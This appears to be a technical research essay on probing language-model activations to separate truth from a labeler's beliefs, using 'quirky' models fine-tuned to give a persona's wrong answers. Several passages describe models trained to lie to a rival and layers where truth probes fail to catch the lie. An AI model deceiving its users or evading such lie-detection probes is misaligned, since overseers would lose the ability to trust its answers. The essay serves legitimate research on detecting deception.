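A full linear probe can use any direction, which helps when the activations vary for reasons unrelated to the label. Suppose the label *y* is 1 or −1, one number in the activation is *y* + *u*, and another is *u*, where *u* varies widely and independently of *y*. The class averages differ only in the first number, so the simplest probe's score is a multiple of *y* + *u*, and *u* may obscure the label. A full linear probe can subtract the second number from the first and recover *y* exactly. *Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) corrects for such variation by multiplying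 δ by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together within each class.

Sparse and low-rank probes are intermediate in size. A sparse probe uses only a few of the numbers in the activation. For a yes-or-no label, every linear probe has a single row of weights, so its rank is always 1. "Low-rank" must therefore mean restricting the probe to a few directions, such as those in which the activations vary most.

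A probe with a hidden layer computes several weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and combines the results. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also uses a probe of intermediate complexity. This probe adds a low-rank quadratic term to a linear probe, so it can multiply pairs of features.

The losses below are invented, in bits per label, for labels that split evenly.

| Probe | Truth, 1,000 labels | Belief, 1,000 labels | Truth, 10,000 labels | Belief, 10,000 labels |
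|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Linear, 50 numbers | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Linear, all numbers | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| One hidden layer | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Two hidden layers | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

### Four outcomes

If linear probes do about as well as larger ones for both labels, probe size doesn't distinguish truth from belief. The experimenter then has to compare codelengths or label counts.

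In the invented example with 10,000 labels, by contrast, a linear probe decodes only the truth well. Adding a hidden layer barely helps the truth probe but reduces the belief probe's loss from 0.78 to 0.25. This could happen if Bob made his mistake only when the first number in a sum was odd, and the model represented truth and oddness separately. Conversely, in the language inference data, a linear probe might detect the word "not", and so predict Bob's answer, at a model layer where a probe still needs a hidden layer to find the truth.

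When the probe needs a hidden layer to decode each label, it may be computing part of both answers. Repeating the sweep at the model's later layers would show whether the model completes that computation itself. Repeating it on an untrained network would show how well the probe can decode the labels without anything the model learned in training.

Finally, every probe may stay near 1 bit for both labels. The activations could still contain the information, since the belief labels look almost unreadable with 1,000 labels and quite readable with 10,000. If the model gives the labeled answer, a linear probe should succeed on the last layer's activation just before that answer. This is because the model computes its scores for the next word from that activation with a linear function, apart from some rescaling. A failure there suggests a mistake in the experiment.

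### How linear truth has looked

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared several kinds of probe for distinguishing factual from hallucinated answers, using three existing datasets and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The difference of class means had an average AUROC of 0.834, LDA with a stabilized covariance estimate had 0.920, and a linear probe with a strong penalty on its weights had 0.952. Adding a hidden layer of 256 neurons changed the last figure by at most 0.002. About 200 of the roughly 4,000 numbers in each activation were enough to reach 98.3 percent of the full AUROC.

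Truth was therefore linear in these datasets, although the class means alone didn't capture all of it. This may not hold for answers a model writes itself. In a pilot on one Qwen model, the direction between class means computed from the existing answers had an AUROC of only 0.477 on the model's own answers.

The strength of the penalty can change which outcome the sweep appears to show. On instruction-tuned models, Lee and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.957 from a linear probe with a strong penalty and 0.950 from a probe with hidden neurons. With a penalty a thousand times weaker, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.935, which would make truth seem partly nonlinear.

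Other comparisons also found small gains or none. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a hidden layer of 128 neurons improved the AUROC of medical truth probes by an average of 0.037 on facts not used in training. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), probes with hidden layers were less accurate than linear ones. When a larger probe does worse, the cause is too few labels or unsuitable training, not the activations, because two hidden neurons are enough to reproduce any linear score. If ReLU(*z*) is *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, then ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*) = *z*.

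### Probes that compute the answer

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* reports a larger gain, with three-hidden-layer probes beating LDA by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Poor covariance estimates don't explain this gap, because LDA had more than 640,000 training examples for each model, and stabilizing the estimate made almost no difference. With only 20,000 examples, LDA fell further behind, by about 0.13 for both Llama and Qwen.

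But these probes had to predict whether the word "True" or "False" after an answer was the right one. Suppose the activation contains one number *t*, which is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and another number *c*, which is 1 for "True" and −1 for "False". In a balanced sample, no linear combination of *t* and *c* has a loss below 1 bit. Two hidden neurons can compute

ReLU(*t* − *c*) + ReLU(*c* − *t*) = |*t* − *c*|,

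which is 0 when the word is right and 2 when it is wrong. The probe would then be perfectly accurate even though the model had never compared the word with the answer. The paper concedes that its larger probes may be doing something like this. A belief probe could do the same with the truth and a cue for the labeler's mistakes.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed the classic test for this problem. They point out that if an activation preserves all of its input, a flexible enough probe with enough labels can learn any task from it. They devised the random part-of-speech tags that Voita and Titov later used as control labels, and measured each probe's *selectivity*, its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control tags. These are their results for layer 1 of ELMo.

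| Probe | Real tags, percent | Control tags, percent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 on the control tags. Cutting it to 10 neurons barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and neurons during training, was the most popular way to limit probes at the time, but it didn't reliably improve selectivity. Hewitt and Liang also found that the larger probe often mislabeled singular names, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspect that it detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them, which the linear probe was less able to do.

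Selectivity can help an experimenter choose a probe, but it can't show whether truth or the labeler's beliefs are easier to decode. Both sets of labels apply to the same activations, so they share the same control labels. Subtracting the same control accuracy from both scores leaves the difference between them unchanged.

A control made by shuffling the real labels within groups is more useful here, because truth and belief get different controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from different positions in a chain of reasoning. For the control, it shuffles the labels among activations at the same position and trains a probe with the same form and penalty. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they were detecting more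 than position. For geographical questions, the experimenter could shuffle labels among places in the same country. If a labeler is wrong about entire countries, this would leave the belief labels almost unchanged. The control probe would then do nearly as well as the real one, and the belief probe might only be recognizing countries.

### What small probes miss

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue against preferring small probes at all. They consider it a false dichotomy to ask whether a probe has learned the task or read the answer from the activation. The entropy of the labels minus a probe's expected loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between labels and activations, so the probe with the lowest expected loss gives the tightest bound, whatever its size. In the invented example with 10,000 labels, the full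 linear probe gives a lower bound of 0.22 bits per belief label, and the largest probe gives 0.76.

The objection is correct if the aim is to measure information. But mutual information can't distinguish truth from belief if the text determines both and the activations preserve all the information in the text. The same paper shows that, under mild assumptions, a sentence's activations together preserve all the information in the sentence. It concludes that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Plotting loss against probe size is one way to measure this.

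Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argue that probes should be judged on both size and accuracy. When they allowed only very simple probes, a code that only identified each word looked better than BERT's activations. A comparison restricted to the smallest probes would likewise favor Bob's negation rule, which depends on a few words. They recommend keeping the *Pareto frontier*, the set of probes for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate.

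Some researchers compare probes of different forms by measuring a probe's complexity as how well it memorizes shuffled labels. This measure fails when there are few labels. An unpenalized linear probe on 4,096 numbers can almost always memorize 1,600 labels perfectly, so it would count as no simpler than a deep network.

How well a small probe works can also depend on the test questions. *Generalizable Probes* reduced Gemma's activations from 2,304 dimensions to the 64 in which they varied most. With 64 dimensions, the probe kept 85 percent of the above-chance AUROC it had with all 2,304 on trivia questions like those in its training set, but only 56 percent on questions about more obscure subjects. With 16 dimensions, it kept 72 percent on the first kind and did no better than chance on the second.

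However, restricting a probe to a few well-chosen directions can help it generalize. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) trained probes for deception and sycophancy on three directions taken from a model's activations while it answered questions as various personas, such as a whistleblower or a spin doctor. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes on full activations, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Such a probe fits only four parameters, but the three directions also contain information from the choice of personas. In a comparison of truth and belief, the directions could favor whichever label the personas were closer to.

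### Letting the data choose the probe

*Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) combines probes of different sizes. It uses a version of the online code that trains *K* probes side by side and gives each one a weight. The method encodes each label with the weighted average of the probes' predictions, then multiplies each probe's weight by the probability it gave to the correct label and rescales the weights to sum to one. Before the next label, it moves a small share of the weight between probes, so that a large probe that predicts poorly at first can still gain most of the weight later. This share shrinks as labels accumulate.

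The additional bits for switching are few. Following the best sequence of probes with *s* switches over *n* labels adds at most about

(*s* + 1) log₂ *K* + *s* log₂(*n*/*s*)

bits. With five probes, 1,600 labels and one switch, this comes to about 15 bits. Large probes are allowed, but their high early losses lengthen the code if they get weight before they have learned the task. This answers the worry that a small probe will miss something without making large probes free.

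Li and colleagues tested the method only on image models. On photographs of everyday subjects, the code usually favored probes with at most one hidden layer. On tasks such as counting objects or estimating distances, it usually favored three or more. Replacing linear probes with deeper ones changed how the six image models ranked by accuracy, and one fell from third to fifth.

The weights would show when the truth and belief codes each shift to a larger probe. In the invented example, the truth code could use linear probes almost throughout, while the belief code would eventually give more weight to a probe with a hidden layer. The controls are still necessary because the total codelength wouldn't show whether the hidden layer was extracting a belief already represented in the activations or computing it.

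### Parameters inside the model

Researchers can also measure size by how many of the language model's own parameters they have to train. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap. As the number of trained parameters grew, the share recovered followed an S-shaped logistic curve across several kinds of task and model. The paper treats its counts as upper bounds.

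A linear probe on 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters, and one with ten hidden neurons has 40,981. These counts don't show that eliciting an ability is simpler than reading a yes-or-no label. A probe's weight multiplies one number the model has already computed, whereas changing a parameter inside the model alters everything the later layers compute from it, so a small change can redirect much of the model's existing computation. The gap may also include more than ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* distinguishes learning the required answer format, which happens early in training, from acquiring a capability.

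The effect of training a few parameters therefore depends on the rest of the model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 worked examples of reasoning substantially improved a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion improved little or got worse. Training only 0.03 percent as many parameters also substantially improved the 32-billion-parameter models.

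Control tasks are harder to interpret when the model takes part in the probing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier, and this method reached 74.48 percent accuracy on random part-of-speech tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the paper, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe can memorize, but here the model's own layers may have helped memorize the tags.

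An experimenter could train the same randomly chosen model parameters on truth labels and then on belief labels, and count how many parameters must be trained to reach a given loss on each. This would measure how much the model has to change to report the truth or the labeler's beliefs, whereas a probe measures how complex a function it takes to read them from the unchanged model.

### A procedure for the sweep

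1. Divide the questions into training, validation and test sets once, and use the same division for the truth, belief and control labels.
2. Search the same probe forms, widths, penalties and learning rates for both label sets, with the same number of trials. Select settings by validation loss, because AUROC ignores overconfidence.
3. Try the full range of penalties at every width. Otherwise a badly penalized linear probe can make a label look nonlinear.
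4. Repeat the sweep at several training-set sizes, with several random draws at each size.
5. For each label and training-set size, report the smallest probe whose loss is within a stated tolerance of the best probe's loss. Report the best loss too.

With a tolerance of 0.02 bits, the smallest adequate truth probe in the invented example uses 50 numbers when there are 1,000 labels and all the numbers when there are 10,000. The smallest adequate belief probe has one hidden layer in both cases, but its loss is 0.80 bits with 1,000 labels and 0.25 bits with 10,000. So with 1,000 labels, even the best probe can barely predict the labeler's beliefs.

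The tolerance should be larger than the noise in the comparison. Testing both probes on the same questions reduces this noise, because a hard question tends to raise both losses. If the differences between their losses have a standard deviation of 0.3 bits per question, the average difference over 2,000 test questions has a standard error of about 0.007 bits, so a tolerance of 0.02 bits is about three standard errors.

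## Findings from models fine-tuned to imitate a mistaken persona

Quirky models, which answer correctly as Alice and make systematic errors as Bob, can be used to test whether the truth can still be decoded while a model repeats Bob's mistakes. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned 96 of them, eight for each of the 12 datasets, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In most of these models, a probe can decode the truth even when the model is about to give Bob's answer. There is much less evidence on whether a probe can decode Bob's answer when the model is about to answer truthfully.

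### Moving a probe from Alice's contexts to Bob's

Developers can check a model's answers in only some situations, which these experiments represent with prompts that name Alice. Mallen and colleagues fit a probe to truth labels in Alice's contexts, then test it in Bob's contexts on questions where the two would answer differently. In a harder version, they train the probe on easy questions and test it on hard ones, because people are also better at checking answers to easy questions.

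This can only work if the activations in Bob's contexts still contain the truth in a usable form, and they do. A linear probe trained on truth labels had an AUROC of 0.862 in Bob's contexts and 0.867 in Alice's, so fine-tuning a model to give Bob's answers barely made truth harder to separate from falsehood.

To summarize how well a probe transfers, Mallen and colleagues use the *performance gap recovered*:

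PGR = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

PGR measures where a probe's score falls between a floor, taken from the untruthful contexts, and a ceiling, taken from the truthful ones. A PGR of 0 means that the probe only matches the floor, and a PGR of 1 means that it matches the ceiling, so the persona's name makes no difference. The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which are two copies of a prompt with different answers attached. When trained only on Alice's contexts, it recovered 89 percent of the gap in Bob's. When the probe also had to generalize from easy questions to hard ones, it recovered 75 percent.

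Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the harder test on two models of about 3 billion parameters. BTLM is a transformer, like the original quirky models. Mamba is a recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size memory from token to token instead of looking back at all the earlier tokens. They used 11 of the 12 datasets, leaving out city populations because every easy question had the same answer. They report the AUROC of both the probes and each model's own answers, so we can calculate the gap recovered for each dataset. The table shows these results for Mamba with the simplest probe, the difference of class means.

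| Dataset | Model's answers, Bob's contexts | Model's answers, Alice's contexts | Probe, Bob's contexts | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 92% |
| Addition | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 84% |
| Hemispheres | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 81% |
| Subtraction | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 67% |
| Squaring | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.52 | −9% |
| Multiplication | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 271% |
| Capitals | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 | undefined |

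The ratio is informative when the gap is large, as it is for authors and addition. It is not very informative for multiplication, where the probe does far better than the model's own answers even in Alice's contexts, and it is meaningless for capitals, where there is no gap. Averaging the AUROCs over all 11 datasets before dividing gives 76 percent for Mamba and 70 percent for BTLM, close to the original 75 percent, which came from other models and a different probe.

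The average also hides tasks on which probing failed completely. On modular addition and squaring, the average AUROC over all the probing methods was about 0.5 for both models. Mamba's own answers to modular addition scored only 0.59 in Alice's contexts, so it may not have represented the truth at all. But its answers to squaring questions scored 0.77, so on some hard questions the activations must have contained information about the truth that a probe trained on easy questions in an earlier layer didn't detect.

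### How few labels it takes to find the truth

Most of the probes in these experiments learn from truth labels, but two learn from the structure of contrast pairs. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that make sense together. It minimizes the average over all pairs of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities sum to one. The second term keeps the probe from meeting that condition by outputting 0.5 for every input. *Contrastive representation clustering* (CRC) subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and takes the direction in which the differences vary most. Neither method identifies which end of its direction means "true", so an experimenter has to determine that with a few labels.

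Paulo and colleagues report these average AUROCs against the truth on Bob's hard questions:

| Probe | Fitted on | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | Alice's easy questions | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy questions | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| LDA | Alice's easy questions | 0.72 | 0.66 |
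| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CRC | Alice's easy questions | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| CCS | All questions | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| CRC | All questions | 0.69 | 0.66 |

(Their summary gives 0.52 for logistic regression on contrast pairs with BTLM, but the scores they list for the individual datasets average 0.71.)

CRC's probe takes almost no bits to describe. In the transmission game, the sender and the receiver can both compute CRC's direction from the activations, so the sender needs only one bit to specify which end means "true", plus a few more to set the scale and offset that turn scores into probabilities. However, CRC's AUROC of about 0.7 is too low for a short code.

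Bits can be counted the same way for random directions, which Mallen and colleagues also tried. Two people who share a random seed can draw the same direction without exchanging any bits, and choosing its sign takes one bit. Picking the best of 1,024 random directions would take ten. So if a random direction separates true statements from false ones better than chance on new questions, the difference between them must be spread widely through the activation, and a trained probe shouldn't need many labels to find some of it. For the same reason, a random direction is a useful baseline for belief labels.

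CCS did much worse when fitted on a mixture of Alice's and Bob's contexts, with its average on Mamba falling from 0.71 to 0.54, probably in part because its loss function doesn't distinguish the truth from other consistent sets of answers. If Bob believes that 480 + 15,363 is 25,843, he also rejects the claim that it isn't, so a probe that tracks Bob's beliefs can bring both terms of the loss to zero, just as a probe that tracks the truth can. So can a probe that predicts the model's upcoming answer. In Alice's contexts, all these probes agree on the questions the model gets right, but when contexts are mixed, nothing in the loss favors the probe that tracks the truth. Some of CCS's success therefore came from the experimenter's choice of contexts, which contains information about what is true even if no question has a label.

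Yet CRC lost only 0.02 on each model when fitted on all the data. On sentiment questions with Mamba, CCS fell from 0.98 to 0.51 and CRC from 0.98 to 0.97. The direction of greatest variation evidently still tracked the truth there in a mixture of contexts, although the method does not guarantee this.

### An attempt at a better probe

EleutherAI, the research group that released the quirky models, later tested whether other logical properties of truth could help to locate it. Its method, VINC-S, scores a direction *w* by a weighted sum of four quantities. The score increases if the direction separates statements widely, gives similar scores to paraphrases of the same statement, gives opposite scores to a statement and its negation, and separates the average true example from the average false one. Each quantity has the form *w*ᵀ*Aw* for some matrix *A*, so the best direction of unit length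 is the leading eigenvector of

*α*A(variance) + *β*A(invariance) + *γ*A(consistency) + *σ*A(supervision).

No iterative training is needed. Setting every weight except the last to zero gives the difference of class means. Weighting variance and consistency equally, with all other weights set to zero, gives CRC.

The additions hardly helped. Averaged over all layers, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.63 for the difference of class means and 0.611 for CRC. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly, while consistency under negation made the results worse. Variance was at least as useful as the labels. The group tried varied prompt templates and a standard template around each paraphrase. They found only small effects throughout and called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

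The setup may have lowered all the scores. The method reads the activation at an answer attached to the prompt, but the quirky models' fine-tuning ended with the prompt and so did not cover activations of this kind. Still, the finding that variance is useful agrees with CRC's results. If truth is one of the larger sources of variation between paired statements, unlabeled activations provide much of the information needed to locate it. Nobody has reported whether the same is true of Bob's beliefs.

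### The drift toward the model's output

The successes come mostly from the middle layers. In later layers, the probes that Mallen and colleagues trained in Alice's contexts increasingly tracked the model's output, which in Bob's contexts is Bob's answer.

The drift occurs because the truth and the model's upcoming answer are nearly always the same in Alice's contexts, so a probe trained there can follow either one. In early layers, the model has not yet computed its answer, and only the truth may be available. By the last layer, the activation has to determine the next word, so the answer is strongly represented. A penalty on large weights favors the stronger signal, which is increasingly the model's answer in later layers.

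The rule for choosing a layer is to use the *earliest informative layer*, the first one where the probe's AUROC in the contexts it was trained on, minus 0.5, reaches 95 percent of its maximum over all layers. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the rule picks the first layer at 0.88 or above. Choosing this layer requires no labels from Bob's contexts. EleutherAI found that nearly every version of VINC-S with a variance term worked well at this layer, and that differences between methods were visible only when results were averaged over all layers.

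However, Jayabahu's models, which learned to tell an ally a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite, show that a middle layer isn't always early enough for a truth probe to work. In a reward-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a probe fitted only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.000 on rival trials at layers 18 to 21 of 32, and only 0.056 at the final layer. The same kind of probe was perfect at earlier layers. During training, the final-layer score fell sharply only as the model came close to lying on every rival trial, while the bit remained decodable in the middle layers.

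There is not always a safe layer. When Gemma-2-9B had to infer the bit, the truth became decodable only in later layers. In a 1,000-trial repeat of that experiment, the probe fitted only on ally trials scored at most 0.551 at any sampled layer and fell to 0.374 at layer 40. This model answered allies correctly only 73 percent of the time and lied to rivals on 55 percent of trials, so it was less consistent than a well-trained quirky model. Still, the result suggests that the earliest informative layer works best for facts a model retrieves early, and less well for answers it has to work out shortly before giving them.

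The truth can be easy to decode even when a probe fails to transfer. In the Gemma example, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial could still decode the truth perfectly. A codelength measured within the rival trials would reflect how easily the truth can be decoded there, rather than the failed transfer.

### What the fine-tuning did and didn't teach

Not every quirky model has learned Bob's errors. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, checked this for new versions they made from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On some datasets, the loss on held-out questions began to rise before the model had learned to treat the two personas differently. This happened with modular addition and authors for Mistral, and with science questions, hemispheres and authors for Llama. They also say that Llama failed to learn the difference in language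 inference. If a model still gives true answers in Bob's contexts, it is unsurprising that a probe can read the truth there. A failure to learn the difference may also explain why Mamba's answers about capitals scored equally well under both names.

Johnston and colleagues often saw the models learn to answer correctly first, and only later learn to answer differently for Bob. If the loss on Bob's labels stays high for longer, the online code needs more bits for them. But this order isn't strong evidence that Bob's rule is harder to learn, because the mixture of training examples would produce it anyway. Suppose half the prompts name each persona and Bob is right 78 percent of the time, as in the language inference sample. The true answer then matches the training label for 89 percent of the prompts, and a model that hasn't yet learned to use the name does best by always giving the true answer.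 Testing whether Bob's rule is harder to learn would require fine-tuning separate copies of the model on Alice's labels alone and Bob's labels alone, and comparing the two loss curves.

Their method of checking whether a model is quirky comes close to the comparison that this subject needs. They give the model each question under both names and compute the loss of its answer against both sets of labels. If ℓ(*label*, *name*) is the average loss, *quirkiness* is

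½ [ℓ(Bob's, Alice) − ℓ(true, Alice) + ℓ(true, Bob) − ℓ(Bob's, Bob)].

A model that ignores the name scores 0, because it loses under one name whatever it gains under the other. The four losses, measured in bits, are codelengths per label, one for each combination of label and context. They are computed from the model's own output distribution, so they involve no probe and include no bits for learning. They measure which answer the model gives, not what else could be decoded from its activations.

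Johnston and colleagues made their new versions because, in the original data, every truthful prompt contained the name Alice and every untruthful one contained Bob. A method meant to detect a change in how the model answered could therefore succeed by detecting the name. They used 16 names for each type of persona and tested the detector on names absent from its training data. With Mistral, detection got worse or stayed the same on every dataset except modular addition.

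Even so, their detectors could often distinguish the two types of persona. A detector that measures how far an activation lies from those in trusted contexts had an average AUROC of 0.816 with Mistral. It did about as well on questions where both personas give the same answer (0.828) as on questions where they differ (0.790), so it was responding to something about the persona rather than to false answers. A probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements was worse at recognizing Bob-like contexts, with an average AUROC of only 0.642 and a score of 0.408 on addition. What the models represent when they answer as Bob doesn't look much like their representation of ordinary human misconceptions, which limits how much the quirky models can reveal about a simulator of real people.

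These results are weaker evidence about models trained without LoRA. Mallen and colleagues used LoRA to make the 96 released models, and Paulo and colleagues and Jayabahu also used it. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small low-rank additions to them, which can redirect an existing answer without changing how the model computes it. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and a model trained from the start on Bob's answers might never form a representation of the truth.

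The evidence on scale is also limited. The largest of the original quirky models has 12 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Johnston and colleagues had less success detecting Bob-like behavior in Llama 3.1 8B than in the less capable Mistral 7B. But Llama had learned the errors less well, and the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish a trend.

### Three hypotheses and four costs

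Mallen and colleagues consider three hypotheses about what quirky models represent, which they call *context-dependent*, *context-independent* and *chameleon*, and test them with transfer scores. Restating these hypotheses in terms of decoding difficulty takes some interpretation, because each one needs four predictions, covering how hard truth and Bob's answers are to decode in each kind of context. The table gives one interpretation, for a layer before the model's output is determined.

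| Hypothesis | Truth, Alice's contexts | Truth, Bob's contexts | Bob's answers, Alice's contexts | Bob's answers, Bob's contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent | Low | High | High | Low |
| Context-independent, truth only | Low | Low | High | High |
| Context-independent, both answers | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Chameleon | Low | Open | Open | Low |

If the model's representations depend on context, the model would compute only the answer it has to output. It would represent the truth in Alice's contexts and Bob's answer in Bob's, using unrelated activation directions. A truth probe trained on Alice's contexts would then do no better than chance on Bob's.

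On the context-independent reading, the persona's name affects what the model does with its knowledge, but not the knowledge itself. Truth is equally easy to decode in both contexts, and a probe trained in one works in the other. To produce Bob's answers, the model might either work out both answers every time and use the name to choose between them, or work out only the truth and convert it into Bob's answer at the end, for instance by raising the first digit of a sum.

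A chameleon direction follows the truth in Alice's contexts and Bob's answer in Bob's contexts, so a probe transferred from Alice's contexts to Bob's has an AUROC near 0 on questions where Bob's answer is wrong. This does not determine the two remaining costs, because the model may also represent the truth in another direction. The last layer of Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma fits this description, since the truth was perfectly decodable there even though probes fitted on ally trials were almost perfectly wrong about it.

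For truth, the evidence from middle layers favors the context-independent reading. Truth probes separated the answers about equally well in both contexts, and a single probe usually worked in both. In later layers, the chameleon reading fits better. Each hypothesis may therefore describe a different range of layers or a different dataset.

Almost nothing is known about Bob's answers, which are the only point on which the two versions of the context-independent hypothesis differ. Bob's answers also matter most for the original worry, because a model would have a human simulator ready for a reporter to use if it always worked out Bob's answer, but not if it did so only when asked to speak as Bob.

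The closest published test seems to be one in which Paulo and colleagues moved probes in the reverse direction, from Bob's contexts to Alice's. They report that this also worked, but their description doesn't make clear whether the probes had learned truth labels or Bob's labels. If they learned truth labels, the test has no bearing on Bob's beliefs. If they learned Bob's labels and then predicted the model's truthful output in Alice's contexts, they were tracking the model's output in each context. Neither version fits a new probe to Bob's labels in Alice's contexts, which would be needed to measure how easily those labels can be decoded there.

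Mallen and colleagues released code for creating the datasets, fine-tuning, testing transfer and detecting anomalies. Its documentation doesn't mention codelengths, and no later study appears to have published them for truth and Bob's answers in quirky models.

### Why the existing scores can't stand in for codelengths

All the probing results above are AUROCs, most of them from transfer tests. An AUROC can be high even when the probe would give a long code for the labels. In an extreme example from Johnston and colleagues' science questions, over 99 percent of the easy questions were labeled "true" and over 99 percent of the hard test questions were labeled "false". A probe that learned from the easy questions to give "true" a probability of 0.99, whatever the activation, would need about 6.6 bits per label on the hard ones, compared with one bit for guessing. Even a probe that ranked the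 hard questions perfectly could produce a long code if its offset came from the easy ones.

Conversely, a transferred probe with an AUROC of 0 has a very high loss, but a new probe trained on labels from Bob's contexts might reach a low loss within a few dozen examples. The figures of 0.862 and 0.867 also don't show whether truth took more labels to learn in Bob's contexts than in Alice's.

Even the codelengths would need careful interpretation on the diagonal of the table, where the label matches the answer the model is about to give. That label is bound to have a short codelength in the last layer. A better comparison is between the codelengths for truth in Bob's contexts and for Bob's answers in Alice's contexts, where the probe has to find an answer that the model isn't going to give.

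### The missing experiment

The materials for this comparison already exist. The experimenter would take several quirky models and the original models they were fine-tuned from, and compute the quirkiness of each fine-tuned model. The experimenter should separately analyze models that haven't learned Bob's errors, since they show what the probes return when there is nothing persona-specific to find.

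Language inference and hemispheres are good datasets to start with because all four combinations of truth and Bob's answer are possible and can be balanced. Each question would appear once with an Alice-like name and once with a Bob-like name, using many names of each kind. At every layer, the experimenter would then compute four online codes, one for truth and one for Bob's answers in each context, with the same questions, order, cut points and choice of penalties.

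The original models, before fine-tuning, are the most important control. Bob's rule for language inference depends on a few words, so a probe may need few bits to decode his answers even from a model that was never trained on them. Suppose that decoding his answers in Alice's contexts takes 0.30 bits per label before fine-tuning and 0.28 after. Then fine-tuning has made almost no difference, and the number of bits is low because the rule is simple. If decoding takes 0.80 bits before and 0.28 after, the fine-tuned model has probably begun to compute Bob's answer even when imitating Alice. The same comparison for the truth in Bob's contexts would show whether training a model to imitate Bob increases the number of bits needed to decode the truth.

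A fifth and sixth code would test whether one probe can work in both contexts. In the invented example used earlier, encoding 1,600 truth labels takes 710 bits, 150 of which go to learning the probe. Using a separate probe for each context would take 1,420 bits. If the truth has the same form in both, a single probe that receives all 3,200 labels needs those 150 bits only once and takes about 1,270 bits in total. If the form changes with the name, the single probe saves less, or even needs more bits than the two separate ones. Doing the same for Bob's answers would show whether the model represents them in one form or two. The two versions of a question should go into the same block.

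The experimenter should also report how well the probes transfer, alongside these codes. In Jayabahu's comparison of system prompts, truth probes fitted separately for each prompt varied far more than one probe fitted on a reference prompt, so some of the apparent difference between contexts can come from the probes themselves. The experimenter would score both fresh and transferred probes in bits, testing the transferred ones with and without refitting their scale and offset.

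The number of questions determines how small a difference the experiment can detect. If the difference between the bits needed to decode truth and the bits needed to decode belief has a standard deviation of 1 bit per question, a true average difference of 0.02 bits will be two standard errors from zero with about 10,000 questions, and a difference of 0.1 bits with only 400. The addition dataset is large enough to detect either difference, although Bob's rule there would first need a cue that makes him right some of the time. Only the 0.1-bit difference would be detectable with the smaller language inference datasets.

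## Decoding the beliefs of story characters and played roles

Bob's mistakes follow a rule that quirky models learn only in fine-tuning. People make mistakes for other reasons, such as missing an event or living at a time when everyone believes something false. Pretraining text is full of such people, so language models may represent their beliefs without fine-tuning. Researchers have looked for these representations using story characters, stated opinions and historical roles.

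### An all-knowing observer and a barista

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used short stories from BigToM, a test of whether models can reason about what other people know. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement about what is in the pitcher follows each version. Zhu and colleagues gave every statement two labels, one for whether an all-knowing observer would believe it and one for whether Noor would.

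| Noor sees the swap | Statement | Observer believes it | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
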